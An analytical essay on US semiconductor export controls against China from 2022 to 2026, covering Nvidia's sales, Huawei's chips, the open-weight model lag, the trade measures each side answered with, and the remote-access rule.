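Nvidia's revenue from China didn't collapse immediately. Including Hong Kong, it rose from $5.8 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to $10.3 billion in the next and $17.1 billion in the one after. China's share of Nvidia's total revenue fell from 21 to 13 percent over the same period because sales elsewhere grew faster. Research spending rose from about $7 billion to $13 billion. The loss of research money that the industry feared hasn't happened at Nvidia, though the worldwide AI boom may have hidden losses that would show up in a weaker market.

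The equipment makers also did better than they had expected. China's share of sales rose from 28 to 37 percent at Applied Materials between the 2022 and 2024 financial years, and from 31 to 42 percent at Lam Research. Chinese factories were buying machines for older kinds of chips that the rules don't restrict, and probably stockpiling in case the rules tightened.

Investors expected export controls to hurt American suppliers. In 2024, Matteo Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reported that shares of American companies whose Chinese customers came under controls fell by about 2.5 percent relative to the market around the announcements, a combined loss of some $130 billion. The study covers earlier controls as well as the chip rules, so it doesn't isolate the losses from the October 2022 package.

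The large losses came in 2025, when Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly on H20 stock and orders, and expected to lose a further $8 billion in sales the following quarter. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. By October he put the share at zero. Chinese regulators had by then discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips, so the US controls did not cause all of the fall.

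### Chinese chips

Chinese officials predicted in 2022 that the controls would backfire on the United States. Huawei's AI chips are the best test of that prediction, but estimates of how many it makes differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, later put the figure at around 800,000, partly because it counted chips built from silicon that TSMC had made for Huawei through an intermediary.

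Even by the higher figure, Huawei is far behind Nvidia. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, calculated total computing power by multiplying estimated chip output by performance per chip. In December 2025 he put Huawei's total at about 5 percent of Nvidia's for that year and expected it to fall to 4 percent in 2026.

Each Huawei chip is also weaker than Nvidia's. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 12,500. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has a TPP of 15,800, and the B200, which Nvidia was selling in 2025, reaches 36,000. Huawei's published plan for 2026 included a chip with a TPP of about 8,000, lower than the 910C's, although it handles some low-precision formats better. Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking more chips together. Its 384-chip system does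 more arithmetic than Nvidia's 72-chip rack but uses about four times as much electricity.

The controls gave Huawei customers but also limited what it could sell them. China's chip factories lack the most advanced lithography machines, which the Netherlands has kept from them since 2019, and high-bandwidth memory is scarce. Beijing had been paying for self-sufficiency through a national chip fund since 2014, before the controls, but the controls probably persuaded more Chinese companies to buy domestic chips they would otherwise have avoided. Sullivan's third question was whether China has an immediate substitute. In 2025 it had one, but it was inferior and in short supply.

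China's share of the world's AI computing power is also low. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that about 10 percent of global compute has gone to China since 2022 and 72 percent to the United States. They count chips by country of arrival, so China's share excludes chips that its companies rent abroad. The figures also don't separate the effect of the controls from that of American companies' huge spending on data centres, which would have reduced China's share anyway.

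### Chinese models

Most measurements of the gap in AI models compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which stay on the developer's servers. They do not directly measure how far China is behind the United States, though the two gaps are easy to confuse because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a general benchmark index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* makes a similar comparison using Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a research group that rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time.

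| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general index, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| Raschka, general index, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (United States) | 177 days |
| Barry, cybersecurity, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla, task length, September 2026 | open models as a group | about 4.4 months |

Amazon's Ergo makes it harder to attribute these lags to export controls. No American rule stops Amazon from buying chips, yet Ergo is almost three months further behind than the Chinese model. Developers' skill, budgets and release decisions all affect how far a model lags.

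In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using one set of benchmarks for models of all ages, because every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made.

The leading American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic disclosed three such models in December 2026, and that the newest was well ahead of anything the company sold. The real gap may therefore be wider than the public one.

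Chinese developers also used American hardware. DeepSeek trained V3, the base for its R1 model, on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 export rules. Others have used rented or smuggled chips, or distilled American models. A three-month lag could mean either that the controls did almost nothing or that they stopped China from taking the lead.

The United States said the controls had a military purpose, but no public measurement covers Chinese military AI. The closest evidence comes from cybersecurity tests. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, has been on the Entity List since January 2025. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which the model still built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. The controls didn't keep that ability out of China, though half a year's warning helps if defenders use it to repair their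 software.

Anthropic's figures help explain how a country with a tenth of the world's compute can stay so close. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shows that the company's models have become better at predicting text. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That suggests the improvement came from better algorithms and data as well as bigger training runs. Fifty thousand Ascend 910Cs, running at 40 percent of their top speed, could do 10^26 operations in about two and a half months. That many chips is a quarter of a year's output on Kessler's low estimate, so the controls are unlikely to stop a large Chinese company from training a model with that much compute.

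Export controls can limit how many experiments a Chinese laboratory runs before training a model and how many customers it serves afterwards. Researchers find better algorithms by testing many of them, and each test uses chips. A laboratory can copy some results from published papers, but it needs computing time to make its own discoveries. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

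## How each side's measures answered the other's, from 2022 to 2026

China answered the October 2022 rules with statements and a WTO case. It began imposing its own trade restrictions in 2023, after the United States had persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to add controls. From then on, the two sides' measures often came within days of each other. Timing alone is weak evidence of retaliation because officials need months to draft a licensing system, though they can hold back a finished one until it is useful. China's own statements are better evidence, and in them China rarely ties a measure to a particular American one.

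| US or allied measure | Chinese measure | Days between | Link stated by China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese equipment controls, 31 March 2023 | security review of Micron | 0 | none |
| Dutch equipment controls, 30 June 2023 | gallium and germanium licensing | 3 | denied |
| October 2023 rules, 17 October 2023 | graphite licensing | 3 | none |
| High-bandwidth memory controls, 2 December 2024 | ban on mineral exports to the US | 1 | complained of US export controls |
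| US tariffs, 2 April 2025 | tariffs, company listings and rare-earth licensing | 2 | yes for the tariffs, no for rare earths |
| Entity List extended to subsidiaries, 29 September 2025 | wider rare-earth controls | 10 | cited afterwards as a grievance |

### Machines, memory chips and minerals

After the October 2022 rules, ASML and Tokyo Electron could still sell Chinese factories many machines that their American competitors could not. In January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an unpublished agreement. Japan then announced export licensing for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. The Dutch rules covered ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, which print circuit patterns through a film of water. Neither government named China as the target.

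On the day of Japan's announcement, the Cyberspace Administration of China opened a review of Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips. In May it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products, citing serious security risks that it did not describe. Micron estimated that about an eighth of its worldwide revenue was at risk. Chinese customers could buy similar memory from Samsung, SK Hynix or domestic suppliers, so China could target Micron without much disruption at home. This suggests a trade motive, but China has not publicly confirmed one.

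Controls on gallium and germanium were a more natural reply to chip controls, since both metals go into semiconductors and China produces about 98 percent of the world's raw gallium. MOFCOM said its licensing requirement targeted no country. Wei Jianguo, a former vice-minister of commerce, told China Daily that it was "just a start" and that China would go further if the restrictions on its technology sector tightened. Exports of both metals stopped in August 2023, then resumed as MOFCOM issued licences. It is less clear whether the graphite controls were a reply, because China already had temporary controls on graphite, and the October 2023 notice dropped some of them while making others permanent.

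China's ban of 3 December 2024 was effectively retaliation for the restrictions BIS had placed on high-bandwidth memory the day before, though it was not labelled as such. MOFCOM's notice named the United States, prohibited in principle the export to it of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and barred all sales of dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses) to American military users. When it announced the ban, the ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls. In the notice, it also threatened people in other countries who passed the goods on to American buyers. The ban was difficult to enforce, as American chip controls have been. Reuters reported in 2025 that the United States had imported more antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico in five months than in almost three previous years combined.

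### The diffusion rule and the bargaining of 2025

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere. It exempted buyers in 18 allied countries from most limits and capped sales to about 120 others, typically at the equivalent of 50,000 H100s per country through 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the rule also controlled model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. It was meant to create a "trusted technology ecosystem" that foreign adversaries could not enter.

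The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply, after protests from industry and American allies. This was not a concession to China, as on the same day BIS announced guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls, on the theory that Huawei had made them with American technology without a licence. BIS soon softened the wording, but MOFCOM still warned that anyone who helped enforce the guidance might be breaking Chinese law.

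By then the two governments were also fighting over tariffs, which were a more immediate cause of China's next measures than the chip controls. On 4 April, two days after President Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world, China imposed a 34 percent tariff on American goods and began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets working at high temperatures in car motors and missiles. China also put 16 American organisations on its export control list, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). China called the tariff a countermeasure but described the rare-earth licences as a security measure that applied to every country.

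China's rare-earth licences then began to affect US chip policy. This is the best-documented exchange in the sequence because American officials described it as one. Magnet shipments fell so far that Ford briefly closed a factory in Chicago. In late May BIS restricted sales of chip-design software to China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in June that the US would lift such measures as the magnets arrived. BIS lifted the software restrictions in early July. Later that month it agreed to license Nvidia's H20, which it had restricted in April, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the H20 as a "negotiating chip".

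### How China's October controls reached goods made abroad

On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies* (2025) quotes Joseph Hoefer, a technology lobbyist, who feared that American firms would be "tied up chasing ownership records". Ten days later MOFCOM added five rare earths to its control list, along with battery materials and industrial diamonds. It also claimed authority over some goods that never pass through China. A seller outside China would have needed a MOFCOM licence for:

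- certain foreign-made goods in which controlled Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 percent of the value;
- certain foreign-made goods produced with Chinese technology for mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling rare earths;
- controlled Chinese materials on their way from one foreign country to another.

A Japanese company selling a German carmaker magnets containing a little Chinese dysprosium could therefore have needed Beijing's permission, much as a Taiwanese company needs Washington's permission to sell an A100 in Shenzhen. China's technology test works like the US foreign direct product rule. Its content test resembles a separate US rule on foreign goods containing controlled US parts, which usually applies when those parts exceed 25 percent of the goods' value, though the threshold is zero for some items.

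MOFCOM also included a 50 percent ownership test and case-by-case review for chips at 14 nanometres or below, both close to American rules. China's requirement applied to buyers in every country, with exemptions for medical emergencies and disaster relief, while the 2022 US chip rule applied only when the destination was China.

US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called China's controls a "global supply-chain power grab", and Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. On 12 October, MOFCOM accused the US of a double standard. It said the American control list had more than 3,000 items while China's had about 900, and that China would approve eligible civilian sales. The item count is a weak argument, since a shortage of a single kind of magnet can stop a car factory. The charge of hypocrisy is fair but applies to both governments, because China had spent three years calling this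 kind of reach illegitimate "long-arm jurisdiction" before writing its own version with a threshold of 0.1 percent.

MOFCOM listed the Affiliates Rule among the American actions that had soured relations since talks in September. It may well have timed its notices in response to that rule, but it is unlikely to have drafted several coordinated notices in ten days.

### The truce and its two-month extensions

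Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025 and agreed to a truce. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year. China suspended its October controls and the December 2024 mineral ban for the same period. The deal did not cover the American chip thresholds or China's April rare-earth licences. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) describes the licences as still in force.

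The suspensions ran out in November 2026 without a permanent agreement. Both governments extended them by two months, following trade talks in New York and Washington in September:

| Suspended measure | Old end date | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's October 2025 controls | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's mineral ban | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

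The American date comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). MOFCOM did not explain why it extended the suspension of its October controls only briefly, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It also extended relief for the 16 organisations on its export control list and, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) reports, for 11 on its separate list of "unreliable" companies. The suspension has never covered the ban on sales to the American military.

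### Selling the restricted chips

When BIS restricted the H20 in April 2025, it told Nvidia that the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. By August it was issuing licences, and Nvidia had agreed to give the US government 15 percent of the revenue. The payment did nothing to prevent the chip's use in a supercomputer, and its legal basis was uncertain because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

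In December 2025 Trump went further and permitted sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the US government. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than six times the H20's. BIS formalised the policy in January 2026. The agency would consider applications case by case, limit sales to China to half the volume sold in the United States, and require an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips. The government collects its 25 percent as an import tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan for testing.

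Administration officials defended the sales on security grounds, arguing that Chinese developers who rely on Nvidia will not build up Huawei. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to get them "addicted" to American technology. That policy is coherent but hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that these chips are too dangerous to sell. The volume cap and the testing are at least aimed at security. The payments and the use of the H20 in trade talks support China's charge that Washington treats national security as flexible. They weaken the Trump administration's position more than that of the officials who wrote the original rules, most of whom had left government by then.

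In July 2025 China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip, citing proposals in Congress for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that any existed, and the regulator published no evidence. Officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. The Financial Times reported that some of them had found Lutnick's remarks insulting. They also had an industrial reason, since H20 sales took orders from Huawei and other domestic suppliers. When the H200 became available in January 2026, Chinese customs officers at first blocked it, but the government then let a few large companies import some.

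China objected to losing access to American chips, then limited its own companies' access to them. The two positions are compatible if China's main aim is independence from American suppliers, but they make it harder to argue that withholding the H20 did grave harm.

### Renting chips abroad

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Later that month, Washington moved to close a loophole involving Chinese companies' overseas units, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*. The October 2023 rules had already required licences for sales to such units, so the move tightened existing policy more than it created new policy. MOFCOM responded on 4 June by asking the United States to end "discriminatory measures", as reported in Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026), but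 it announced no countermeasure. The ministry used the phrase "AI hegemony" in July, and Xi visited the White House in September.

A larger gap was that Chinese companies could still legally rent Nvidia's best chips by the hour in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had asked for comment on this practice in 2023. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released on 16 November and in force since 19 November, restricts it. Anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews applications case by case. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

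"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, counted across a single data centre or several linked ones. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, and the cluster's total of 32 million would be well over the limit. At 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough chips for small projects and for running finished models on a modest scale, but not enough in one place to train a leading model. It could try to rent just under the limit from several unconnected data centres, but it would then lose the fast links that large training runs need.

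The rule still applies to a chip after its sale. For example, a Malaysian company that lawfully bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 for local customers would now need a US licence to rent half of them to a Chinese developer. This requirement applies even if the company took no part in the original export, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable".

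The same rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule also formally repeals the worldwide AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced. The new controls are narrower, but they give Washington more say over what foreign owners do with chips they already have.

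In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security took the unusual step of crediting Treasury and the National Security Council with directing and writing its rule. Treasury, under Bessent, had led the 2025 trade talks with China and negotiated the truce that the rule tested.

Both Chinese ministries replied on 17 November. MOFCOM accused the United States of interfering in "normal trade and cooperation" between Chinese companies and other countries, and of departing from what the two presidents had agreed. It promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export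 restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026). The term "long-arm jurisdiction" fits this rule better than any earlier one.

MOFCOM didn't specify its countermeasures, and none seems to have followed in the next week. China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi met at the APEC summit in Shenzhen as planned, but that the meeting brought no tariff changes. On 24 November, with the American rule already in force, MOFCOM extended the suspension of its mineral ban. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under the ministry, calling this a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". The extension also keeps the ban available in late January, three weeks before the American licensing deadline.

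### Diverted chips

BIS based the rule partly on the risk of smuggling, and there is good evidence that smuggling happens. American prosecutors announced in December 2025 that they had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Little is known outside the trade about its total size. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024.

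The most prominent allegation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres*). Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 1 December 2026, two House committees questioned him behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had acknowledged under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China. Huang said in a written statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any (EconoTimes, 2026, *Meeks Says NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Acknowledged Chip Diversion to China*). Both accounts could be true, since other companies could have supplied the chips.

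Huang's defence is that Nvidia did not know. The committee's Republican chair called this "willful blindness" (CBS News, *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks*, 2026). The phrase matters legally because the export rules count awareness of a high likelihood as knowledge. Gioino reports that a Republican senator is demanding the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what warnings the company had received (*'Troubling and potentially telling'*, 2026).

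Congress is pressing for stricter enforcement. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five that now need licences, and BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or by lowering their standing in the US export control system.
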